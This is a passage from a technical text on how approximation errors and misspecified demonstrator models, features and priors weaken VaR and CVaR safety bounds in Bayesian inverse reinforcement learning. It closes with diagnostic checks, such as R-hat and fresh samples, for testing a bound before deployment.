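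For smaller ε the inequality can be sharpened. Liang and Luo show that the worst case takes a share ε of the probability away from the best returns and moves it to L. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, turn this into a formula, which for returns reads

CVaR under P at α ≥ ε/(1 − α) × L + (1 − ε/(1 − α)) × CVaR under Q at α + ε

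In the two-plan example, the detour has a CVaR of −10 at level 0.95 and above, and the possible returns range from −30 to 10. With ε = 0.01, the first inequality gives a lower bound on the true CVaR of −10 − 40 × 0.2 = −18. The sharper one gives 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × (−10) = −14. Like the first, it becomes uninformative once ε reaches 1 − α.

Both inequalities need a lowest possible return, but some reward distributions, such as the gamma-distributed costs in the machine-replacement problem, don't have one. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker bound for these cases. If only the variance of the loss is limited, the bound on the error in CVaR shrinks in proportion to √ε instead of ε, so making it ten times smaller requires making ε a hundred times smaller. The paper also shows that no better rate is possible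 without stronger assumptions about the tail.

### Wasserstein distance

Total variation does not depend on how far apart two reward functions are. If every weight in Q were off by 0.001, the two distributions might not overlap, so ε could be 1 even though every return would be nearly right. The Wasserstein distance W measures this kind of error better. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

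Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, prove that

|CVaR under P − CVaR under Q| ≤ W / (1 − α)

where W is the distance between the two distributions of the return. The proof follows the same steps as before. When a return moves by some amount, its shortfall (σ − X)₊ changes by no more than that amount, so the expected shortfalls under P and Q differ by at most W for every σ. No limit on the range of returns is necessary.

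With linear rewards, W is at most the length of the policy's feature-count vector times the Wasserstein distance between the two weight distributions. The same error in the weights can therefore make W much larger for a policy with large feature counts, such as one that idles for 100,000 steps of an Atari game.

A small W does not protect a VaR bound in the same way. If 10% of the probability lies exactly at the bound under Q and just below it under P, W is tiny but the coverage drops by ten points. The engineer has to lower the bound by a margin t, and then

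P(return ≥ b − t) ≥ α − W/t

This holds because a return under P can be below b − t only if the matching return under Q is below b or the two returns differ by more than t. The probability that they differ by more than t is at most W/t. With W = 0.1, lowering the bound by 2 units keeps the posterior probability at 90% or more.

### Density ratios

A third guarantee applies if Q never understates the probability of a reward function by more than a factor of M, meaning P(R) ≤ M × Q(R) for every R. Summing over any set A of reward functions gives P(A) ≤ M × Q(A), so the probability that a bound computed at level α fails is at most M(1 − α). With M = 2, a 5% chance of failure becomes at most 10%, and computing the bound at α = 0.975 restores the 95% guarantee.

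CVaR has a similar correction. The adversary described earlier, whose worst average equals the CVaR, can make reward functions up to 1/(1 − α) times as likely as under P, and therefore up to M/(1 − α) times as likely as under Q. The CVaR under P at α is therefore at least the CVaR under Q at 1 − (1 − α)/M. With M = 2 and α = 0.95, the engineer can use the CVaR under Q at 0.975 as a lower bound on the CVaR under P at 0.95.

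However, M is infinite if Q gives zero probability to any region that has positive probability under P. It is also infinite if P and Q are Gaussians with the same mean and Q is narrower, because the ratio P/Q grows without limit in the tails.

### Small Kullback–Leibler divergences

Variational methods usually fit Q by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the exact posterior, KL(Q‖P), which is the average of log(Q/P) over reward functions drawn from Q. Pinsker's inequality converts it into total variation:

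ε ≤ √(KL/2)

A divergence of 0.005 allows ε = √0.0025 = 0.05, at which the CVaR guarantee is empty for α = 0.95. Actual divergences are usually far larger. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) reports that the divergence of a variational approximation from the exact posterior can easily be anywhere between 1 and nearly 500. When the divergence is above 2, the upper limit from Pinsker's inequality exceeds 1 and so doesn't constrain ε.

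The inequality is almost exact for events with a probability of about one half, but it is too pessimistic for rare ones. Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, gives the exact divergence needed to move a quantile. For an event with probability q under Q and p under P, the smallest possible KL(Q‖P) is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With q = 0.05 and a divergence of 0.005, p can be at most 7.5%. A VaR bound at 0.95 therefore holds with at least 92.5% probability, compared with the 90% guaranteed by Pinsker's inequality.

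For CVaR, even the exact formula allows a serious error. Suppose a policy's return is either good (H) or disastrous (L), and L has a probability of 5% under P but only 3% under Q. The divergence is just 0.0049. The CVaR at 0.95 is L under P, but under Q two fifths of the tail has return H, so Q overstates the CVaR by 40% of the difference between H and L. This is about the largest error possible with a divergence of 0.005.

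If the returns have no fixed range, a small divergence limits the error even less. Huggins and colleagues compare a standard Gaussian with t-distributions, which have heavier tails. As the number of degrees of freedom falls towards 2, the variance of the t-distribution grows without limit, but the KL divergence stays below 0.12. If the exact posterior of a return is the t-distribution with 2 degrees of freedom and the approximation is the Gaussian, the 95% bound computed from the Gaussian holds with 87.9% probability, and the exact CVaR is −6.2 instead of the Gaussian's −2.1. Fixing the scale of the weights rules out infinite variance, but Q can still leave out a thin tail of very bad returns.

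Huggins and colleagues also point out that KL divergence stays the same when every quantity is rescaled. It therefore can't bound an error measured in reward units without some information about the size of the tails. They prove that the Wasserstein distance bounds the errors in the mean and standard deviation.

### Gaussian posteriors with the wrong spread

Suppose returns are Gaussian and Q has the correct mean, but its standard deviation is r times the correct one. The bound at 0.95 then lies 1.645r true standard deviations below the mean, so the true posterior probability that the return exceeds it is Φ(1.645r), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

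If Q has 30% too little spread, then r = 0.7 and the probability is Φ(1.15) = 87.5%. The total variation distance is 0.17, so the general guarantee would have been only 78%. The probability of failure grows by a larger factor at stricter risk levels. At α = 0.95 it rises from 5% to 12.5%, a factor of 2.5, and at α = 0.99 it rises from 1% to 5.2%, a factor of more than five. To get a true 95% from this Q, the engineer would have to set α to about 0.99.

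Errors in correlation can be worse than errors in spread. A mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so it takes little compute to fit. Suppose a robot has often seen a demonstrator choose between gravel and grass, but never with a paved road available. It has learned how the two surfaces compare with each other, but not how much worse both are than the road. Let the weights of gravel and grass each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The mean-field Gaussian with the smallest KL(Q‖P) has the correct means, but gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

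One policy spends an extra unit of time on each surface, so its performance depends on the sum of the weights. Another moves a unit of time from grass to gravel, so its performance depends on their difference.

| Policy depends on | Variance under P | Variance under Q | r | True probability of the 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.8 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 70% |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.38 | 1.38 | 99% |

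The bound is far too high for the first policy and too low for the second. Under Q the two policies look equally risky. If they have the same mean return, the bound is 1.0 below the mean for both, but it should be 3.2 below for the sum and 0.7 below for the difference. A risk-averse robot would choose the wrong policy if the riskier one had even a slightly higher mean.

A risk-neutral robot would still choose correctly, because Q has the right means. An approximation can therefore be good enough for maximising average return but useless for BROIL.

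### A missing reward function

In the two-plan example, suppose the sampler never finds sample 1 and gives the other 19 samples equal probability. The worst 5% of 19 samples is less than one whole sample, so CVaR is again the lowest return. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, the two lowest returns are 6 − 2p under samples 2–4 and −10 + 20p under sample 5. The best policy under Q makes these equal by setting p = 8/11, which gives a CVaR of 4.55. Under the full posterior, the policy's true CVaR is its return under sample 1, which is 6 − 36 × 8/11 = −20.2.

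Leaving out any other single sample gives exactly the same ε of 0.05 and the same KL divergence of 0.051, but the consequences differ.

| Sample left out | Probability of shortcut | CVaR under Q | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/7 | −4.29 | −4.29 |
| Sample 1 | 8/11 | 4.55 | −20.2 |
| Sample 5 | 0 | 6 | −10 |
| Any other | 2/7 | −4.29 | −4.29 |

Plummer therefore proposes to judge an approximation by the decision it leads to. The approximation is adequate if the decision that is best under Q loses no more than a chosen tolerance under P. By this standard, dropping sample 2 is harmless, while dropping sample 1 lowers CVaR by 15.9 points.

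A VaR bound would not have revealed the problem, because the missing disaster affects only the measure meant to account for it. With sample 1 missing, the policy's VaR under Q is also 4.55. The true posterior probability that the policy earns at least that much is exactly the stated 95%, because sample 1 is the only sample under which it earns less.

### Why optimisation finds these errors

Let C_P(π) and C_Q(π) be the CVaR of policy π under the two distributions. Let π_P be the policy with the highest C_P, and π_Q the policy with the highest C_Q. Then C_Q(π_Q) ≥ C_Q(π_P) and C_P(π_Q) ≤ C_P(π_P). Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

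C_Q(π_Q) − C_P(π_Q) ≥ C_Q(π_P) − C_P(π_P)

So Q overestimates the performance of the policy chosen by optimisation at least as much as that of the truly best policy. With sample 1 missing, Q gives the correct CVaR for the truly best mixture but overestimates the chosen mixture's CVaR by 24.7.

If Q underestimates a policy's CVaR, the optimiser tends not to select that policy, even if it is a good one. If Q overestimates the CVaR by enough, the optimiser selects the policy, and the reported bound is too high by the same amount. This is more likely with a larger set of policies, because there are more whose CVaR Q could overestimate. If the error is at most e for every available policy, the chosen policy's true CVaR is at most 2e below that of the best one.

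*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the optimizer's curse, a related bias in decisions fitted to a finite data set. Fresh reward samples remedy that bias but do not help against errors in Q, because they also come from Q and so will never include sample 1, however many the engineer draws.

Loss-calibrated inference tries to make the approximation accurate where errors would most affect the decision. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) explains that loss-calibrated methods include the action's expected utility in the objective used to fit Q because ordinary approximate inference is not designed to produce good decisions. For a BROIL policy, this would mean fitting the tail of the return distribution more carefully than the middle. But the tail depends on the policy, so a Q calibrated for one policy may give a poor bound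 for another.

Optimising CVaR can also be fragile when the error is tiny. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a heavy-tailed case with two options, one of them truly better, in which adding or removing a single observation can change which option has the better estimated CVaR. The probability of such a reversal falls as the number of observations, n, grows, but more slowly than 1/n.

### What common approximations do to the bound

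A Markov chain that stays in one cluster of reward functions makes the missing-sample problem more severe. If the clusters it never visits have posterior probability m and it samples the rest correctly, the total variation distance between its samples' distribution and the posterior is exactly m. A VaR bound at α then holds with probability at least α(1 − m). If the chain misses half of the posterior, a 95% bound may hold with only 47.5% probability. Once m reaches 1 − α, the missing clusters can make up the entire tail, and the CVaR can be wrong by the full range of returns.

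A chain is less dangerous if it visits every cluster but in the wrong proportions. For example, if it spends 2% of its time in a cluster with a posterior probability of 10%, ε is 0.08, and a 5% tail can grow to at most 13%.

Bayesian REX holds its features fixed. If P is the posterior for the whole network, with every weight uncertain, almost all reward functions drawn from P use slightly different features. Q then puts all its probability on a set of reward functions that has probability zero under P, so ε is 1. The inequalities for total variation and density ratios then give no guarantee. The Wasserstein inequality still can, if every plausible change to the features has only a small effect on the policy's return.

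A Laplace approximation covers only one peak of the posterior, like a Markov chain stuck in one cluster. Its spread comes from the curvature at that peak, so it is also too narrow if the posterior is sharply curved there but has long tails. Bounds computed from it then fail more often than stated.

Variational methods differ in which parts of the posterior they preserve. QVIRL, from Bajgar and colleagues, models correlations between Q-values explicitly, so it avoids the mean-field error described above. The older AVRIL, from Chan and van der Schaar, ties its reward distribution to a single estimate of the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues explain that this greatly reduces the distribution's variance, because the true posterior also includes uncertainty about the optimal policy. The reward distribution also reverts to the prior if the tie is too weak and shrinks towards a single reward function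 if it is too strong.

In their 100 random gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues also optimised policies under the posteriors of QVIRL and AVRIL. They scored these policies on ValueWalk's samples, which stand in for the exact posterior. The table includes the earlier ValueWalk result for comparison.

| Posterior used | Policy optimised for | Mean return | CVaR at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 107.7 | 62.1 |
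| QVIRL | Mean | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 27.1 | 14.0 |

Optimising CVaR with QVIRL reduced the mean return by almost 17 points and did not measurably improve the tail, where the gain was 0.7 points and the standard errors were about 3 to 4. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL represents the tail of the posterior less accurately than its mean. Yet QVIRL's intervals for single-state rewards had almost exactly the right coverage. An approximate posterior can therefore have accurate intervals for individual rewards and still be a poor basis for a cautious policy.

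AVRIL's mean-optimised policy had a much worse CVaR than random behaviour, which scored −17.1. Optimising CVaR instead improved the policy's CVaR by about 100 points, so caution can help even when the posterior is badly overconfident. The score was still far below that from optimising CVaR with ValueWalk's samples. These scores measure the quality of the policies, not how much each method overestimated the CVaR of its own policy.

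### Dropout and ensembles in Atari games

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a neural network, and some researchers treat the resulting variation in its outputs as posterior uncertainty. In an appendix to their Bayesian REX paper, Brown, Coleman and colleagues compared the method's bounds with those from dropout and an ensemble, using the same ranked recordings in five games. The dropout version applied 50 random masks to the last layer of a reward network, each mask switching off each weight with probability 0.5. The ensemble consisted of five reward networks trained from different starting points on different excerpts from the recordings.

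All three methods evaluated the idle policy and policies A to D, ordered from weakest to strongest. The table gives the idle policy's lower bound.

| Game | Bayesian REX | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | −1,557.1 | −3,385.7 | −5,643.7 |
| Breakout | 1.0 | 3,912.4 | −95,987.2 |
| Enduro | −31.7 | 849.8 | −3,875.9 |
| Seaquest | 842.5 | 10,478.5 | −28,209.7 |
| Space Invaders | 3.8 | −8.6 | −311.9 |

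The units differ between methods, so bounds can only be compared within a column. With dropout, the idle policy had a higher bound than all of A to D in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest, and the highest bound of any policy tested in Breakout and Seaquest. With Bayesian REX, the same error occurred for all four policies in Seaquest but only for policy A in Breakout. It did not occur with the ensemble.

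Counting every pair of policies gives a fuller picture.

| Pairs in the correct order | Bayesian REX | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle policy against A to D | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| A to D among themselves | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

Dropout thus ranked the ordinary policies perfectly but usually failed to detect the exploit. The ensemble always detected the exploit but ranked the ordinary policies no better than chance. In Breakout, its bounds ranked A to D in reverse order. In Space Invaders, it gave the idle policy a higher bound than the two best policies overall, which the researchers had trained on rewards from Bayesian REX.

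Game length explains much of this pattern. In Breakout, the dropout network predicts a mean return of about 0.06 per step for the idle policy and 0.05 for policy A. All 50 masks act on the same features, so they largely share the error of assigning reward to idling, and over almost 100,000 steps even the 5th percentile of the predicted return becomes very large. In the ensemble, the networks' predictions diverge more as games get longer, which lowers the bounds for long games whether the player is idle or skilled.

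The comparison also has some technical weaknesses. The idle Breakout games lasted 7,000 steps in the Bayesian REX test and 99,994 in the other two. The ensemble and dropout figures also include variation between games, which a bound on the average return should exclude. This is clearest for policy A in the ensemble. The researchers subtracted each network's average prediction for A, so A's average is 0 in every network. Its bound in Beam Rider is still −119.5, entirely because of differences between games.

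Brown, Coleman and colleagues note a more basic problem with dropout, which is that its distribution does not shrink to a single answer even with unlimited data, whereas a posterior narrows as evidence accumulates. The width of the dropout distribution depends partly on the chosen dropout probability, so no fixed risk level gives a known coverage.

Agents were also trained on the rewards from each method. In Seaquest, those trained with dropout and with the ensemble scored 0, while those trained with Bayesian REX averaged between 606 and 735 points. The ensemble's agent scored 0 even though the ensemble had given the idle policy a very low bound in this game.

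## When the assumed demonstrator, features or prior are wrong

A perfect sampler would remove the computational errors described so far, but the bound would still depend on a model of the demonstrator, a list of features and a prior. The proof that coverage matches posterior probability assumes that all three are right. Jewson (2026) writes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that such assumptions almost never hold in practice, and that more data generally does not correct a wrong likelihood.

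### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

Brown and Niekum also tested their bound in 200 gridworlds with a demonstrator who took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one 20%. For β above 1 and up to 10, the bounds on VaR at 0.95 were highly accurate and tighter than the worst-case feature-count bound. Higher values of β made the bounds tighter still, but at β = 50 they often fell below the true regret.

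An invented example shows the same pattern. A demonstrator passes 20 junctions and chooses between two routes at each. The better route is always worth 0.3 more, but the demonstrator picks at random 20% of the time, so 2 of the 20 choices are wrong. The learner correctly assumes that the difference in reward between the routes is the same at every junction, and its prior for that difference is uniform between −1 and 1. The table gives the exact 0.95 VaR of the regret at one junction for a policy that always takes the worse route. The true regret is 0.3.

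| β | Most likely gap | Bound after 20 choices | Bound after 200 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Under the softmax model, an error rate of 10% implies a gap of ln(9)/β, so at β = 50 the learner concludes that the demonstrator hardly cares which route to take. With the true gap of 0.3, a demonstrator with β = 50 would choose wrongly about three times in ten million, so a single mistake is strong evidence against the true reward function. Offsetting that mistake takes 21 correct choices when the alternative is a reward function that makes the routes equally good, compared with four at β = 10.

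More data doesn't help, because with 200 choices and the same error rate (last column) the posterior narrows around the wrong gap. Even the bound for β = 10 then fails. A β of 7.3 would give the right gap here, but no single value works for a demonstrator who errs equally often whatever the size of the gap. The right value would be 44 for a gap of 0.05 and 2.4 for a gap of 0.9.

Repeated observations also make the learner overconfident. If the same state–action pair occurs 30 times, the likelihood contains the same factor 30 times, as though the demonstrator had made 30 separate decisions. Brown and Niekum found the likelihood sensitive to this imbalance and removed duplicate pairs. With a noisy demonstrator, however, removing duplicates discards how often the demonstrator chose each action. Nine correct choices and one mistake in the same state become one of each, which suggests indifference.

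Trinh and colleagues tested their stopping rule in a small experiment with varying shares of suboptimal demonstrations. Its accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of demonstrations were suboptimal, and its false-positive rate stayed below 5% until about 20% were. Their human participants' error rates, 14% and 8%, were below both thresholds. However, the robot showed no clear tendency to compensate for worse teaching by requesting more demonstrations. People may also repeat the same mistake, which can mislead a learner more than scattered errors do.

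### Missing features

Suppose a hospital robot has features for speed and collisions but none for the patient's pain. The true return of a policy π is then

w · μ(π) + v × ν(π)

where ν(π) is the discounted amount of pain and v is its weight. Every reward sample contains only the first term. With γ = 0.9 and a pain feature between 0 and 1, the second term can be as large as 10|v|, and the bound does not cover any of it. Optimising CVaR doesn't help, because pain has a weight of zero in every sample. The optimiser would accept any amount of it for a slight improvement in the tail. Drawing more samples or raising α changes nothing.

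A missing feature can also distort the weights of the features that are present. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm because it is too close to her. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's distance from the table, so the robot wrongly learns to move closer to the table. More pushes of this kind would make the robot more certain of the wrong explanation. In the paper's method, the robot learns less from a correction that seems irrelevant to its features, and this reduced unintended learning in a user study with a real arm.

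*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the idea to whole demonstrations. If no reward function built from the available features explains a demonstration well, a feature may be missing, or the person may have demonstrated imperfectly.

Some features are on the robot's list but hardly appear in the demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) detects them by comparing demonstrations, since an underspecified feature varies more widely than one the demonstrator consistently optimises. The robot describes the uncertain features in words and asks for demonstrations that address them. This recovered the reward significantly better than random questions did. A feature the demonstrator doesn't care about also varies widely, so the robot has to ask whether the feature matters. It cannot ask about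 a feature missing from its list.

### Priors and rewards that demonstrations cannot reveal

In the earlier example, a policy's regret equals an unknown penalty, between 0 and 1, for red ground. The demonstrations are uninformative, so the bound depends entirely on the prior. The three priors below follow the types that Ramachandran and Amir suggested.

| Prior for the penalty | VaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.95 |
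|---|---|---|
| Mostly small (exponential with mean 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Uniform | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| Peaks at 0 and 1 (Beta with both parameters ½) | 0.994 | 0.998 |

Both Brown and Niekum and Trinh and colleagues used uniform priors, and Brown and Niekum left other priors to future work. A uniform prior sounds neutral, but its effect depends on the number of features. If the absolute values of k weights sum to 1 and the weight vector is uniform over that surface, the size of a single weight has a 95th percentile of

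1 − 0.05^(1/(k−1))

Under a uniform prior over non-negative weights that sum to one, the 95th percentile of a single feature's weight is 0.35 for 8 features and 0.046 for 64. An owner who cares equally about only three of the 64 features gives each of those three a weight of one third. Under the prior, the probability that a particular feature has a weight that large is roughly one in 120 billion. Using this prior therefore means assuming that almost every feature matters a little, which may be badly wrong for a robot with a long list of features.

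Jewson notes that the influence of the prior usually decreases as data accumulate. But this requires data that bear on the quantity in question. Let φ be the part of the reward function that affects the demonstrator's behaviour and ψ the part that doesn't. Then

P(φ, ψ | D) = P(φ | D) × P(ψ | φ)

The last factor comes from the prior, and adding demonstrations never changes it. This is harmless if ψ consists only of potential shaping and the environment stays the same, because shaping doesn't change regret in that environment. But if ψ includes a penalty that the robot will encounter and the demonstrator did not, the bound will always depend on the prior.

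### Theorems on small modelling errors

With unlimited data, some wrong models of the demonstrator still lead to a usable reward function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the softmax model recovers the correct optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The demonstrator with 20% random actions meets this condition. But if the learned reward must also rank suboptimal policies correctly, the softmax model can be wrong only about β. A model that assumes optimal demonstrations tolerates no error.

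A bound on regret depends on how much return each mistake loses, so learning the right optimal policy is not enough. With four actions, the demonstrator that acts randomly 20% of the time takes the best action 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Given unlimited data, a softmax learner with β = 50 would infer that every wrong action lowers the return by ln(17)/50 = 0.057, whether it makes the route slightly longer or leads into a ditch.

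The result that a wrong β is harmless also assumes that the learned reward can be rescaled. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly states that a wrong β only rescales the reward, provided the rescaled reward stays within the size limit. Brown and Niekum, and Trinh and colleagues, fix the size exactly, so the reward cannot be rescaled. If β is too high, the posterior must instead put more probability on weights under which the demonstrated choices matter less, such as weights concentrated on features that those choices did not affect.

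Other small errors can be much more damaging in theory. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 (same ranking of policies) to 1 (opposite rankings). They prove that even the slightest error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can produce a distance of at least 0.5 in any environment where actions matter.

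Potential shaping explains the result for the discount factor. Shaping with γ = 0.95 adds 0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, which leaves behaviour unchanged for a demonstrator with that discount factor. For an owner whose discount factor is 0.94, the same addition equals harmless shaping plus 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ reaches 1,000 in some state, that state gains 10 units of reward on every visit. Φ has no upper limit, so any difference between the discount factors, however small, can produce a large error in the reward.

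Skalse and Abate also show that, under any continuous demonstrator model, reward functions that rank policies in opposite orders can produce nearly identical demonstrator policies. This happens, for example, when two reward functions consist almost entirely of the same shaping term, plus a tiny remainder that is positive in one and negative in the other. The demonstrator behaves almost identically under both, even though the remainder alone determines which policies are better.

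These theorems concern the worst case over a very large set of reward functions. A task with eight features and a fixed scale excludes most of the shaping terms that the proofs use, and a prior may make the rest improbable. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set, but warn that it must still contain the true reward function.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They too prove a negative result: with continuous actions, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still cause a huge error in the inferred reward. However, their construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set, which is unlikely to happen by accident. For better-behaved cases they prove

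E[ ‖θ̃ − θ∗‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × KL

where θ∗ and θ̃ are the true and inferred reward parameters, and KL is the average divergence of the assumed model from the demonstrator's behaviour. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the parameters change. The bound limits the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error in the parameters requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

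Their theorem also covers a demonstrator who is more short-sighted than the model assumes, but the bound is large. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.9 for the demonstrator but 0.95 in the model, it allows a divergence of 80. The theorem shows that the error goes to zero as the model improves, but it doesn't guarantee a small error when the model is wrong by a realistic amount.

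Hong and colleagues report more encouraging experiments. They simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, overestimated their control over the environment or were still learning. They also trained a policy to imitate ten people playing a lunar-landing game, in which players often failed to allow for gravity. The reward error fell as the assumed model approached the imitated behaviour, with no sign that small modelling errors caused large reward errors. But each test inferred a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the theory assumes that the data identify the reward uniquely, whereas bounds from reward samples matter most when more than one reward fits the data.

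*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong behavioural model still implies a well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's own, so a learner can estimate the wrong reward very accurately. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that one reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. Under this assumption, the learned reward transfers as well as the expert, apart from the usual estimation error. The assumption covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the objective, but generally not one who makes random errors unrelated to any reward.

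### Learning or weakening the demonstrator model

Demonstrations alone often cannot determine β, since a higher β with smaller rewards fits them equally well. Trinh and colleagues suggest a calibration stage before the real demonstrations, in which the person performs a task with a known reward. β can then be inferred from how often they make mistakes and how much reward each mistake loses. This works if the person is equally reliable in both tasks.

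Learning a more general model of human biases together with the reward is harder. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount Armstrong and Mindermann's result that when a learner is designed to favour simple explanations, there are always degenerate solutions in which the combination of biases and reward fits the behaviour but is wrong.

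Engineers can instead build in more knowledge about the demonstrator. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses separate rationality parameters for choosing a plan and carrying it out, so a clumsy movement need not count as a bad plan. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models demonstrators whose estimate of the reward improves over time, which the standard softmax model does not represent. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations with preferences, ratings and emergency stops, each with its own likelihood. A stop can provide evidence about dangerous behaviour that no demonstration contains. But each additional likelihood has parameters that may be wrong, such as how quickly a supervisor intervenes.

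Flattening the likelihood requires no new theory of human behaviour. The posterior becomes

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R)^w × P(R)

with w between 0 and 1. In the example with two routes, w = 0.1 at β = 50 raises the bound after 20 choices from 0.08 to 0.32, just above the true regret. The most likely gap is still 0.044, because flattening widens the posterior without moving its peak. With 200 choices, the same w gives 0.08 again, since 200 observations at one tenth of their weight count as 20. A fixed w therefore only delays false certainty.

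*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) lists several methods for choosing w from data, some of which aim for correct coverage over repeated samples. Jewson adds that a single w generally cannot correct the uncertainty of all parameters at once, which matters for a policy's return because it combines many reward weights. Flattening the likelihood also gives the prior more influence, so a poor prior does more damage. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) flattens the likelihood to give the prior this influence, because at a high β the likelihood makes prior information irrelevant.

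A likelihood can also limit how much each mistake affects the posterior. Under a softmax model, an action's log probability falls without bound as the action gets worse, so a single bad mistake can dominate the posterior. If the model includes a 20% chance of choosing uniformly at random among four actions, every action has a probability of at least 5%. This model would have matched Brown and Niekum's noisy demonstrator almost exactly, but an engineer rarely knows the form of a real person's mistakes so well.

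### Using several priors

When demonstrations are uninformative, an engineer can compute the bound under several reasonable priors and report the worst result. If the bounds nearly agree, the choice of prior matters little, but if they range from 0.30 to 0.994, as in the example with red ground, the demonstrations don't establish how well the policy performs. The engineer can vary β and the list of features in the same way.

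A more systematic check on the prior allows a share ε of it to come from an unknown distribution. Suppose ε = 0.05 and the demonstrations are equally likely under the known and unknown parts. The probability that a VaR bound at 0.95 fails is then at most 0.95 × 5% + 5% = 9.75%. CVaR has no similar guarantee, because the unknown 5% can make up the entire tail that it averages. If the demonstrations are ten times as likely under the unknown part, that part's share of the posterior rises to 34%.

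Someone unwilling to choose a prior can use sets of rewards instead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses sets of feasible rewards and declared levels of suboptimality. However, VaR and CVaR are undefined for a set without probabilities, and the declared levels may be wrong.

### The case for a conditional bound

Even if the assumptions behind a 95% bound are almost certainly false, an engineer can still use it to find that a policy is unsafe under rewards she already considers plausible. The alternatives also depend on assumptions. The worst-case feature-count bound requires an optimal demonstrator, and the Hoeffding-type guarantees require the right features and far more demonstrations than a person can give. An engineer who rejects every conditional bound would have to deploy the robot without one or not deploy it at all. The experiments by Hong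 and colleagues suggest that improving the model is worthwhile.

Wrong assumptions can make a bound look better, which is the strongest reason for caution. In Brown and Niekum's noisy test, β = 50 gave the tightest bounds because it was wrong, so an owner comparing only the bounds would have preferred the least reliable setting. A report of the bound should therefore state its assumptions in terms the owner can judge. For a household robot, the statement might be: "The regret is at most 0.3 with 95% probability, if the demonstrator makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, only these eight features matter, and crossing red ground is no worse than a collision."

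## Checking a bound before relying on it

An engineer can find many of these errors before deploying a policy. The six checks below start with the sampler and end with the people the policy is meant to serve. She should fix any failure before moving to the next check, because it will also distort the later results.

### Comparing chains

Several Markov chains that start from different reward functions should end up describing the same posterior. The statistic R̂, which Vehtari and colleagues revised in 2019, measures whether they do. The engineer splits each chain in half and calculates

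R̂ = √(estimated variance across all chains / average variance within a half-chain)

for the regret of the evaluation policy. Suppose regret has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each of four chains, but its average is 0.2 in three of them and 0.5 in the fourth. R̂ is then about 1.7, far above the recommended limit of 1.01.

The older version of R̂ failed to detect a chain with only a third of the variance of the other three. This is a serious problem for a risk bound because such a chain has not explored the tail. The revised version uses ranks and repeats the calculation on each sample's distance from the median, which reveals the difference in variance. The effective sample size in the tail also has to be large enough. If the chains are stuck in separate clusters of rewards, their combined effective sample size drops to roughly the number of clusters.

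None of these checks reveals a cluster that no chain has found. Running a different sampler as well gives some protection. Bajgar and colleagues compared PolicyWalk with ValueWalk on a grid with nine unknown rewards, and a statistical test showed no significant difference between the two sets of samples for any of the nine. Ensembles and fitted Gaussians have no chains to compare, so only the checks that follow apply to them.

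### Fresh samples after optimisation

Optimising a policy on a set of samples makes a bound computed from those samples too optimistic, so the engineer then holds the policy fixed and recomputes the bound on new samples. In the earlier example with 40 plans, a fresh set of 59 samples would have a 95% probability of containing at least one return of −100, which would show that the CVaR of 10 was false.

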